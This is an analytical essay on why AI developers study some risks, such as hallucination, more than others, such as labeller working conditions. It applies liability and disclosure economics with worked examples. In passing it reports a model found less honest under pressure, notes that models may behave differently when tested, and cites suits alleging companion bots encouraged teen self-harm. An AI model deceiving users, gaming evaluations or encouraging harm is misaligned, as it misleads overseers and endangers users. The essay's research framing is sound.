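# Which AI Risks Companies Have Reason to Study and Which They Neglect

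## What it means for a company to study or neglect a risk

A small number of companies build the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These companies also do much of the research into what can go wrong with the models, but they study some risks more than others. They heavily study hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces fluently and confidently and that users may believe. They report far less on the working conditions of data labellers, the people (often hired through outside firms) who compare a model's answers, or try to provoke bad ones, so that the company can improve it.

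Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models, covers both false answers and crowd workers in more than 200 pages. Under "Honesty and hallucinations", Anthropic describes a closed-book quiz across 41 topics, breaks the results into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and then describes three more tests. Under "Crowd workers", a single paragraph, Anthropic promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards. It doesn't state there what the workers are paid, how many there are or which countries they work in. Company researchers have also studied false answers theoretically. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

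The contrast could be innocent, since false answers may do more harm in total or be easier to measure. But false answers also drive customers away, while a labeller's bad day at work mostly does not. Four incentives may explain which risks developers have reason to study and which they have reason to leave alone: the threat of lawsuits, the usefulness of the research to the product, the attention of regulators, and the gap between the credit for investigating a danger and the blame for finding one. Testing that explanation requires first clarifying "study" and "neglect", which people use to mean several different things.

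### Study, mitigation and disclosure

A company studies a risk when it finds out how often a harm occurs, how bad it is or what causes it. It mitigates the risk when it makes the harm rarer or milder, and it discloses the risk when it tells outsiders what it found. A company can do any of these without the others. In its paragraph on crowd workers, Anthropic reports contract terms as a mitigation but no study of whether they work. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 on MASK, which measures whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure. It found the model less honest on the test than other recent Claude models, published the result, and released the model with the weakness still there.

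A company can also disclose only part of its work on a risk. OpenAI ran an internal hallucination test on its model GPT-6 Astra and reported it in the document released with the model. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI had given "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of questions. OpenAI clearly studied the problem, but outsiders can't tell how well.

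Outsiders sometimes can't tell that a company has studied a risk. Suppose a developer's staff find a prompt that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. They train the weakness away, check the fix and publish nothing, because a paper would show attackers the method. From outside, the company looks as if it had never considered the problem. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) raises this possibility about research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour steady when it meets strange or hostile inputs. The paper also suggests that companies may withhold a safety technique that makes models more capable, since publishing it would help competitors and perhaps foreign governments, or that staff may not want to go to the trouble of writing a paper.

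A count of papers measures what companies have disclosed, and only indirectly what they have studied. Silence is not evidence of good conduct, because a company that publishes nothing about a risk may have never studied it, studied it and disliked the results, or studied it and had a decent reason not to publish.

### Why research can be worth more to society than to the company

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that produced it. A factory's neighbours breathe its smoke, for example, and neither the factory nor its customers pay for the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies this idea to AI, where many harms fall on third parties. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent,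 the harm to the victim appears in nobody's accounts.

Suppose a study would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $50 million of harm, of which the developer would have borne $4 million in refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. The study would leave society $40 million better off but the developer $6 million worse off. More generally, research that costs *C* and prevents harm *H* is worth doing for society when *H* is greater than *C*. It is worth doing for the developer only when *sH* is greater than *C*, where *s* is the share of the harm the developer would have borne. When the cost lies between *sH* and *H*, the study would benefit society, but the developer has no financial reason to fund it.

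The value of *s* is probably high for false answers, because the person who receives one is often the paying subscriber. It is probably close to zero for labellers' working conditions.

Even a developer that would bear the whole cost of a harm may study it too little, because its rivals also benefit from what it learns. Knowledge is close to a public good, meaning something that one person can use without using it up and that is hard to keep from others. If one company pays to discover why models deceive their users and publishes the answer, its rivals can read it for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the developers of the most advanced AI, argues that companies will likely do too little exploratory safety research because the costs come up front and much of the benefit goes to others. A company can keep more of the benefit by keeping its findings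 secret, but then the rest of the industry has to make the same discovery again.

Some of the benefit of a company's safety work can also go to other firms in its supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a language model provider that sells to several competing firms, each of which builds its own product on the model. Competition generally pushes these downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because it isn't paid for the full value its safety work creates for them.

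This argument is theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It also noted that companies have a reason to invest in safety, since one that releases a risky model may lose its users' trust and its reputation. Economic reasoning gives grounds to expect a gap between private and social value but does not establish its size, and there is no reason to think the gap is the same for every risk.

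### The developers and their public record

"Developer" here means a company that trains and releases large general-purpose models. Delaney and colleagues focus on companies whose models take tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train. They study Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers those three in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), along with Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

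Outsiders who want to know what these companies study can read three main kinds of document. Companies have the most control over research papers, since their staff choose the topic, when to publish, and whether to publish at all.

A safety framework is a developer's policy stating in advance which severe risks it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. In OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, as METR quotes it, if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known threat. OpenAI's policy is not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, safeguards must be in place even during development.

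A model card, also called a system card, accompanies a particular release and reports its tests, limits and risks. Readers often learn from it how a framework worked in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and describes the internal measures OpenAI took as a result, including encrypting saved copies of the model and monitoring its use of tools. Buyers also use what developers report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) notes that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on the developer's results instead of running tests themselves.

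The significance of a gap depends on the kind of document. Developers write safety frameworks about severe risks, so one would not expect them to cover labellers' pay. A card is a more natural place for that topic, so a missing or thin entry there is stronger evidence of neglect. A document's date also matters, because companies revise these documents often. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three days in the month of its release, once to correct health-test scores affected by a misconfiguration. METR's comparison of December 2025 used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and METR's index, *Published company policies*, now lists version 3.4.

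### Four yardsticks for neglect

To say that a company neglects a risk is to say that it studies the risk less than it should. This claim requires a standard for how much the company should study the risk, and at least four are available.

The most principled way to rank risks is by expected harm, which is how likely a harm is multiplied by how bad it would be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard for risk management, which advises ranking risks this way and spending effort in proportion. The paper then tries to rank 24 AI risks. Over three rounds, 272 experts spread 100 points across five severity levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for each risk they knew about. Between rounds, they saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own.

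However, the answer depends on the scale. A risk with a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of minor harm averages 2.3 on the five-point scale. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm scores 3 and looks worse. But the experts' instructions put catastrophe at, for example, more than a million deaths, and substantial harm at 1 to 99 casualties. Measured by expected casualties, the risk with the lower score is more than a thousand times larger. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how much anyone could reduce each risk. A moderate risk that is easy to fix may deserve more research than a terrible one about which research can discover nothing useful.

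Another approach is to compare companies with academics. If university researchers devote a large share of their papers to a topic and developers devote almost none, there is reason to suspect that developers are neglecting it, since academics have no product to protect. But academics can only study what they have access to. Reuel and colleagues point out that reliable evidence on labour practices requires facts that developers hold, such as how many labellers from which countries worked on which tasks. When companies don't disclose such facts, academics may publish little on the topic too, and the comparison would then fail to show that companies neglect it.

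Researchers can also ask experts directly what worries them most. The experts can then weigh factors that a severity scale leaves out, but recent news can also influence their answers.

The last standard is the law, which is the easiest to apply. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify. But companies lobby over such rules, so a developer can influence the standard others use to judge it.

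Overreliance, the habit of trusting an AI system more than it deserves, shows how much the choice of yardstick matters. It came 20th when Saeri and colleagues ranked risks by severity, but 8th when they asked the experts to name their three top concerns. Experts rated severity only in their own fields, while everyone could vote on concerns, which may explain part of the difference. A developer that published almost nothing on overreliance would be making a defensible choice by the severity ranking but leaving a real gap by the ranking of concerns. It would probably face no legal trouble under the two provisions above, because overreliance doesn't fit easily under "catastrophic" or "systemic" risk. By the academic yardstick, the result would depend on a count of papers.

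### Leaving a risk to someone better placed

A company can also do little research on a risk because someone else is better placed to study it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities may be especially well suited to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its answers. The work doesn't require the largest models, which academics often can't get, and it suits the papers that academic careers depend on. If developers did less of it and universities did more, society might lose nothing, since duplicated research wastes money that could go to a risk nobody is working on.

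Whether that excuse holds depends on the risk. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility into capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen), which together make a reasonable test. Capability is widely shared for a good deal of interpretability research, but not for labellers' working conditions. A sociologist can interview the workers, but Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report on this labour with authority.

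In some cases, outsiders should do the work even if the company is already doing plenty. Tests for dangerous capabilities are the clearest example. Delaney and colleagues warn that a developer has some incentive to write tests that its own models will pass, and that an evaluator it pays may have the same incentive. They want governments and philanthropists to support separate tests however much the companies spend on their own.

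## Theory from law and economics: when it pays to know that a product is dangerous

How much of a harm a developer pays for depends a good deal on accident law. If victims can sue successfully, the company has to pay for harm to strangers, so research that prevents the harm is worth more to it. But the same research can also produce the evidence victims use to win their case. Economists and legal scholars have studied this tension for decades, mostly for chemicals, drugs and consumer goods, and their results don't all agree.

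### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for a harm only if it took less care than the law required. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability applied mainly to especially dangerous activities.

Suppose a company sells a product that will do either $2 million or $16 million of harm, with equal chance, and doesn't know which. A safeguard costing $10 million would prevent all of it. Without more information, the safeguard isn't worth buying, because the average harm is only $9 million. But a study could reveal the true figure. The company could then buy the safeguard only if the harm would be $16 million, and the combined cost of harm and safeguards would average $6 million (half of 2 plus half of 10).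 So the study is worth $3 million to society.

Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm as well as the safeguard. Its costs are the same as society's, so the study is worth $3 million to it too. Steven Shavell established the general result in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability leads companies to acquire the socially optimal amount of information and take the optimal amount of care.

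Under negligence, the answer depends on how courts define care. A court might judge the company by the true danger, whether or not the company knew about it. An uninformed company that skips the safeguard would then pay nothing in the mild case, because negligence law doesn't require spending $10 million to prevent $2 million of harm. It would pay $16 million in the bad case, so its costs would average $8 million. An informed company would buy the safeguard only in the bad case and owe no damages, so its costs would average $5 million. The study would again be worth $3 million.

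Now suppose the court asks only whether the company acted sensibly given what it knew. The uninformed company acted sensibly when it skipped the safeguard, so it pays nothing. The informed company still pays $5 million on average, so under this version of negligence, learning the truth leaves the company that much worse off, even before it pays for the study.

Shavell compared several negligence rules and concluded that such details determine whether companies learn the right amount. One is whether courts look only at a company's care or also at its decision to stay uninformed. Shavell and Louis Kaplow found that negligence can also encourage too much research. If the harm in the bad case were $30 million instead of $16 million, an uninformed company judged by the true danger would buy the safeguard as a precaution. A study would let it drop the safeguard in the mild case, saving it $5 million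 on average. But victims would suffer $2 million of uncompensated harm in that case, so society would gain only $4 million on average.

All these calculations take for granted that victims can prove what harmed them.

### Why ignorance can protect a manufacturer

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, criticised Shavell for assuming that victims have some other source of evidence. She was writing about chemicals that may cause cancer or birth defects long after exposure, and their victims usually have no other source.

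Her argument starts from the victim's burden of proof, which is to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. Courts differ over which evidence they accept, but all of them require some scientific research showing that the product can cause injuries of that kind. Some of the missing knowledge can't be obtained, partly because scientists can't ethically feed suspected poisons to people. Other knowledge is missing only because nobody has run an affordable test. Courts hold the lack of evidence against the victim in both cases.

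The manufacturer is best placed to test its product. It knows what the product contains, and trade-secret law may let it keep that information from everyone else. It also receives the complaints and can change the design before the product goes on sale. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, asked 600 companies for information on exposure and manufacturing and got a disappointing response. It had to leave some substances out of its survey of toxicity testing because it couldn't establish what was in them.

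If a manufacturer doesn't test its product for long-term harm, nobody else is likely to. Customers seldom connect an illness with something they used decades earlier, so they won't pay extra for a product that has passed long-term tests. The US government had run animal cancer tests on only 308 substances by 1987, and each test took roughly six to eight years.

A manufacturer that tests nothing can usually expect a victim's case to fail for lack of evidence, while one that tests may create the evidence the victim needs. Wagner calls these outcomes "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge". Some states excuse a company whose testing was "state of the art" when it sold the product. But other states don't, and victims' lawyers can often choose where to sue. Even where the defence exists, a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short. If the company can't rely on the defence,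 victims can use its own unfavourable results against it.

The best-known number in her article comes from a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which found no toxicity information for about 80% of an estimated 48,523 unregulated chemicals in commerce. Chemicals that companies made in large quantities were no better tested than the rest. Pesticides and drugs generally need tests and official approval before sale, and enough data existed for at least a partial health assessment of more than 90% of them, compared with about 10% of the unregulated chemicals. The count of untested chemicals predates 2016, when Congress revised the law to permit more rigorous vetting, as Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) notes.

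These figures show that companies tested little, but not that liability was the reason. Expense and competition could also explain it, since testing a chemical for cancer cost $2 million to $4 million by the mid-1990s and rivals could use the results for free. Wagner acknowledged that nobody could prove that liability rules cause manufacturers to avoid learning about hidden dangers. For her statistical evidence, she compared the number of published court opinions on 43 chemicals with the number of epidemiological studies (studies of disease in exposed people). The correlation was 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. But studies may make lawsuits possible, lawsuits may attract scientists to a topic, or both. She found no such correlation with long-term laboratory studies and called its absence puzzling.

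The history of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, shows more clearly why a company might fear research. Lawsuits multiplied after a single study in 1979 suggested a link with birth defects, but scientists later came to mostly agree that the drug was at most a weak cause of them. A finding can therefore cost a company a great deal even if later research mostly clears the product, so even the maker of a fairly safe product has a reason not to study its risks.

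Wagner limits her argument to delayed harms that could have many causes. If an injury appears immediately, or is a rare "signature" disease that doctors can trace to one substance, victims can prove causation without the manufacturer's help, so ignorance protects the company much less. Some companies stay ignorant of such harms anyway. When toxic shock syndrome spread among American women in 1980, the Centers for Disease Control linked it to tampons and soon afterwards identified the bacterium responsible. Johnson & Johnson had received 150 of the more serious complaints over the previous five years, but had only checked leftover tampons against its manufacturing specifications.

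Wagner returned to the subject in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023). By then, scholars had documented a range of ways, especially in the biomedical field, that corporations influence research on their own hazards, and declining to test is the simplest of them.

### How forced disclosure affects the search for information

Requiring companies to publish whatever they find, though an obvious remedy, may discourage them from looking for bad news. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) built a mathematical model to work out when this happens.

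In the model, each firm sells a different product and doesn't know at first how much harm the product does. A firm can pay to find out, at a price that varies from firm to firm. Under mandatory disclosure, it must tell buyers what it learns. Under voluntary disclosure, it may stay silent, and buyers can't tell whether a silent firm is ignorant or hiding something. At this stage nobody can sue, so buyers bear the harm.

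Suppose, for example, that buyers' values for the product are spread evenly from 0 to 100, production costs nothing, and the harm to each buyer is equally likely to be 0 or 40. People buy if the product is worth at least its price plus the expected harm to them. With price *p* and expected harm *h*, the firm sells 100 − *p* − *h* units and earns *p*(100 − *p* − *h*). Its best price is (100 − *h*)/2, which gives a profit of (100 − *h*)²/4.

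| What buyers know | Harm they expect | Best price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product is harmless | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| The product is harmful | 40 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| The firm hasn't looked | 20 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| The firm is silent and may be hiding something | 26.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 1,344 |

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that checks how harmful its product is will earn 2,500 half the time and 900 half the time, an average of 1,700. A firm that doesn't check has nothing to disclose. Buyers know this and expect the average harm of 20, so the firm earns 1,600. Checking is therefore worth 100, all of it from being able to set a better price.

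Under voluntary disclosure, the value of looking depends on how many firms are informed. Suppose half of 100 firms are. Then 50 haven't looked, 25 have found no harm and announce it, and 25 have found a harm of 40 and keep quiet. Buyers expect a harm of (50 × 20 + 25 × 40)/75, or about 26.7, from each of the 75 silent firms, so a silent firm earns (100 − 26.7)²/4, or about 1,344. A firm that looks can expect half of 2,500 plus half of 1,344, which is 1,922, while a firm that doesn't look gets 1,344. Looking is now worth about 578, nearly six times as much as before.

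The value of information rises partly because an informed firm can hide bad news and earn 1,344 instead of 900. It also rises because buyers now suspect every silent firm, so an uninformed firm earns 1,344 instead of 1,600. The same calculation would give a value of about 450 if hardly any firms were informed and about 800 if nearly all of them were, both far above 100. Polinsky and Shavell prove in general that information is worth more to firms in their model when they may keep it to themselves.

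This doesn't mean that secrecy is better for society. In the example, a silent firm with the harmful product charges 36.7, and each buyer also suffers a harm of 40. More than a third of the firm's customers value the product at less than 76.7, so they lose by buying it. But mandatory disclosure leaves some worthwhile studies undone. Polinsky and Shavell show that when demand is a straight line, as it is here, information is worth twice as much to society as to the firm under mandatory disclosure. A study costing 150 would be worth 200 to society but only 100 to the firm, so the firm wouldn't run it. Voluntary disclosure can also lead firms to spend too much on research, since a firm might spend up to 578 on a study that would be worth only 200 to society even if everyone saw the result. Either rule can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could find no simple test for which one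 will be.

A negligence rule doesn't change these results. Firms in the model take exactly the care the law requires, so they never pay damages, and buyers still bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability, buyers know they will receive full compensation, so they no longer care how dangerous the product is, and the harm becomes a cost to the firm. In the example, a firm earns 2,500 if it knows the product is harmless, 900 if it knows the product is harmful and 1,600 if it hasn't done the research. Research is worth 100 whether or not the firm has to publish the results. Strict liability removes the conflict between disclosure and research, but in this example it leaves the reward for research at the lower figure.

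There is little direct evidence about forced disclosure. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some medical devices and released 6 million adverse event reports that the public had not seen. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) finds that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%. The paper measures innovation rather than safety testing, so it isn't a direct test of the model. It attributes most of the fall to what firms learned about their competitors' products, and less to firms losing the ability to hide their own bad news.

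Disclosure can even protect a company in court. Since 2005, listed companies in the United States have had to publish the main risks to their business. Research by Allen Huang and Amy Zang, accounting scholars at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that the legal language of these warnings helps shield companies from investor lawsuits (HKUST, 2022). But a warning that something might go wrong is much less damaging to a company than a test result showing that it does.

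### Secret tests and the fear of leaks

Polinsky and Shavell's result for strict liability assumes that victims always collect compensation. If a company can affect whether anyone notices the harm, strict liability also distorts its research. Lee (2026), in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, studies harms that nobody can know about until some customers have suffered them. The seller in this model is strictly liable but pays only compensation.

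Such a seller has a reason to test too much, in secret. If it learns of the harm before the public does, it can withdraw the product or try to fix it, which makes the public less likely to discover what happened to the early customers. It also has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. The model doesn't show that either motive is always stronger.

Lee considers two remedies. Courts could award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what compensates the victim, and vary them according to what happened, but setting the right amount would take a lot of information. The simpler option is to give sellers immunity for harm that was truly unknowable, so that they need not fear claims from early victims. Those victims would then bear their own losses.

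### Harms too large to pay for

A company can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers and economists call an injurer "judgment-proof" when a court could order it to pay but the victims could not collect the full amount. The problem is most serious for catastrophes.

Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the most the company can lose is $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million. A $100 million study that led to halving the risk would, on average, save society $500 million in the first year alone, but save the company only $10 million. The company's share of the harm, *s* in the earlier formula, is 2%. The company also has no financial reason to find out whether the disaster would cost $20 billion or $1 trillion, because it would be bankrupt either way.

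Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* makes a standard argument for combining the two. Liability is too weak when injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay, while regulators often know too little about the risk to set the right rules, so using both is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulation can require a company to pay for a test before a disaster, while it still has the money.

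Many of a company's staff and owners would want to prevent a catastrophe regardless of how much a court could collect, because it would harm them too. The theory leaves out these motives, and implies only that the threat of damages adds little to them.

### How courts, insurers and buyers can reward testing

Courts can treat a failure to test as a fault in itself. In 1973, a US appeals court that held asbestos makers liable said that a manufacturer has a duty to test and inspect its product. But Wagner argues that this duty is often circular, because a victim who sues over missing tests must still prove that the product caused the injury, and the missing tests would have been the proof.

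Some courts have counted a company's failure to test or keep records against it. In one Missouri case, a chemical plant had failed to record its toxic releases, so its neighbours couldn't show exactly what they had breathed. The appeals court excused the gaps in their evidence because the company's conduct had made proof impossible. In a breast-implant case, another appeals court upheld $6.5 million in punitive damages against Dow Corning, partly on evidence that it had rushed development and tested too little. Choosing not to investigate a danger therefore carries a legal risk, which a company's lawyers may underestimate.

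Criminal law has a related doctrine of wilful ignorance, which allows courts to treat people who deliberately avoid learning that their conduct is criminal as if they had known. *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), a book on the doctrine, explains that people could otherwise commit crimes in convenient ignorance. The doctrine would be harder to apply to a company's research budget, because a company can nearly always give an innocent reason for not running a particular study.

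Wagner proposed to change the incentives directly. If a manufacturer had not done a minimal set of tests, courts would presume that its product caused a plausible injury to anyone exposed in normal use, unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. If it had done only the minimum, the ordinary rules would apply. If it had done a comprehensive set, published the results and found a low risk, it would be immune from suit even if later research showed harm. This immunity is a safe harbour, a protection that a company earns by meeting set conditions. Companies would have five to ten years to prepare.

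Wagner acknowledges that, under this plan, a manufacturer could stop testing after one worrying result from the minimal tests, since victims would still struggle to prove their case. The plan also depends on knowing which tests to require. The National Research Council had a list of 33 tests for chemicals, and Wagner suggested that one or two short laboratory tests would be enough as a minimum.

Insurers could encourage testing by refusing to cover untested companies or charging them more, but insurance can also discourage it. If an insurer offers every untested company a policy priced for the average risk, a company that tests may learn that it is unusually dangerous and have to pay more, while one that doesn't test keeps the average price. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this uncertainty "classification risk". They show that, once insurance is available, information can have a negative value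 to the company under both negligence and strict liability. Insurers help only if they make testing a condition of good terms, and to do that they need to know which tests are worth demanding.

Buyers can also ask for test results, and a large corporate customer can write the request into a contract. They have more reason to ask when the information would change how they use the product, as in Polinsky and Shavell's example of a drug that is safer when taken with meals. A company then has an added reason to investigate and disclose, because the information makes its product more valuable. It would still prefer to hide sufficiently bad news, unless it faced strict liability with an exception for careless customers. In that case it would want customers to know even the worst news, so that they would protect themselves.

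### Which assumptions fit AI developers

Much of Wagner's account applies to AI. A developer has its models' internals, its training data and records of how people use its products, and outsiders can rarely get all of these. If a harm is delayed and has many possible causes, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the gradual loss of a skill, a victim would struggle to show what the product contributed. The developer could study this much better with its own data, but the study would be useful to the victim's lawyers.

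But AI products differ from chemicals in ways that make ignorance less useful to a company as a defence. A chatbot leaves a transcript, so if it makes a false statement about someone's neighbour or recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the victim can show the court exactly what it produced. The parties may still dispute whether those words caused an injury. Outsiders can also run many tests on a public model for the price of a subscription, without waiting six years for the results. Harms like these fall largely under Wagner's exception.

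Polinsky and Shavell's assumption that buyers can't distinguish ignorance from concealment fits AI well, since a developer's silence about a risk could mean either. Their assumption that the buyer is also the victim is reasonable for false answers, but it fails when someone uses a model to help make a weapon or a fake sexual image, because the harm falls on someone else.

Suppose that in the worked example strangers suffer the harm of 40 and buyers don't care. Without liability, the firm earns 2,500 whatever the truth is, so learning the truth is worth nothing to it, whether or not it must publish. If the firm had to compensate the strangers under strict liability, learning the truth would again be worth 100. A disclosure rule therefore gives a developer no reason to research harms to third parties unless somebody other than the buyer, such as a regulator, a journalist or an employee, reacts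 to what it discloses.

The model also understates the value of research to a developer that can act on the results. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm chooses its level of care before it learns how harmful the product is, so it can use what it learns only to set the price. An AI developer can still retrain a model, add a filter or delay a release after finding a danger. The research is even more valuable when the fix also improves the product.

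Lee's secret testing is also easier for a developer that runs a model on its own servers. A car maker has to recall its cars, but the developer can change the model overnight, and users may never learn there was a problem. The fear of leaks seems realistic too, since a large developer has many employees who could see an internal result and may later leave for a rival or speak to the press.

Two other assumptions look weak. Polinsky and Shavell give each firm a different product, so buyers learn nothing about other firms' products from one firm's discovery. Leading AI models are so similar that a danger in one is likely to raise questions about the rest. A developer that publishes bad news may therefore hurt its rivals as well as itself, which reduces its competitive disadvantage but could also make the whole industry reluctant to look for dangers. The economic models also assume that courts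 know how much care to require. Judges have little settled practice to follow for AI, and lawsuits against developers are only beginning to show which liability rules will apply. A developer that can't predict the standard can't be confident that good testing will protect it, which was Wagner's complaint about the state-of-the-art defence.

The same uncertainty makes a safe harbour hard to design. Toxicologists could agree on a list of tests for chemicals, but there is no equally settled list for deception, emotional dependence or help with weapons, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Immunity in return for weak tests would reward developers for finding nothing. Wagner's presumption against companies that haven't tested at all is less risky in this way, because it only requires courts to agree on a minimum standard of testing.

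The judgment-proof problem needs the least adjustment to apply to AI. Some developers are now valuable enough to pay for most of the harms that reach a court today, but none could pay for a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. The threat of damages gives developers little reason to investigate risks of that size, so a developer that studies them must have another motive.

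## Four incentives and the predictions they yield

Developers test for catastrophes that no court could make them pay for, so something besides the fear of lawsuits must guide their research. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues proposed reputation, regulation and usefulness as incentives, and used them to judge which kinds of technical safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would pursue and which might need money from governments or philanthropists. The framework below keeps usefulness (as "product fit") and regulation (as "regulatory salience"), narrows reputation to the gap between credit and blame, and adds liability as a fourth.

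Delaney and colleagues, who discussed liability under regulation, thought that liability for serious accidents could deter companies from letting AI systems seek power in dangerous ways. But they also thought it could discourage work on model organisms of misalignment (models that researchers deliberately build to show a dangerous tendency), because victims could use the results to argue negligence. Both of these opposite effects are plausible, and a single score for regulation can't represent them.

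Liability and regulation also require different remedies. A new rule may be enough to get developers to study a risk that no official has asked about. But if developers fear that the evidence they produce could make them liable, they may also need some legal protection for honest research.

Delaney and colleagues left out the values of staff and leaders. Reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for all three companies when they started, but it was unclear which research topics that motive would favour. Values are not among the four incentives either, so they could explain why a developer studies something that its incentives discourage.

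### Liability exposure

The legal models suggest that the threat of a lawsuit tends to encourage developers to study a risk when victims can prove their case without the developer's research, and to discourage them when victims can't. A risk's liability score can therefore be positive or negative.

Companies can also avoid creating evidence after an incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. Companies then hide what investigators learn, in case it is used to prove negligence. The evidence for this comes from cyber insurance, and its extension to AI is a prediction.

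Court records are the best public source for scoring liability. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, suggest using lawsuits to identify which harms need research. Their examples include suits against Character.ai, whose companion bots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 copyright suits against model developers. Legal exposure also differs between companies. Analysts quoted in City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic* thought Anthropic faced "significantly less legal uncertainty" over copyright than OpenAI.

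The risk warnings that US-listed companies must publish for investors are a second source. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. The filings named the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false output and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. For discrimination, privacy and employment, the figure was around 40%.

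Allmendinger and colleagues think the difference arises because harms to society rarely give any one person a claim against the company. The pattern also holds within companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned of the type of risk involved before 66% of its system failures, but before none of its harms to society. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found a similar pattern among the world's largest companies, which mostly acknowledged operational AI risks such as discrimination but almost never mentioned the concentration of power, although experts rated it among the most severe risks.

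But these filings are a crude measure of liability. They cover any financial risk, including lost sales, and a harm that would ruin a small company may be too small for a large one to mention. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. The filings have also become less selective. The share of incidents they missed in which AI reinforced prejudice against a social group fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then.

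A filing that lists every risk can't show which ones matter most. Anthropic's IPO filing devoted 69,800 words to risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it contained little about the risks to people other than investors. The scores therefore give more weight to lawsuits and settlements than to warnings.

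Liability scores +2 if victims are already suing over a harm and can prove much of their case without new research by the developer. It scores +1 if such suits are rare or only plausible. It scores 0 if nobody is likely to sue, or if the damage would far exceed what the company could pay. It scores −1 if a victim could win only by using the developer's own findings, and −2 if victims are already suing and lack only those findings.

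### Product fit

Some research makes a product both safer and better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique. Delaney and colleagues point out that it also made chatbots much more helpful. A developer that cared nothing about safety would still pay for that research.

Product fit can also discourage research. People might spend less time using a less addictive chatbot. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that companies have no apparent economic reason to address addiction or the loss of skills, least of all by encouraging people to use their products less.

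One way to estimate product fit is to check whether generally more capable models also do better on a safety test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this for dozens of models. For chat models, it combined scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, weighting the tests so that the combined scores differed as much as possible between models. It ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A result of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse.

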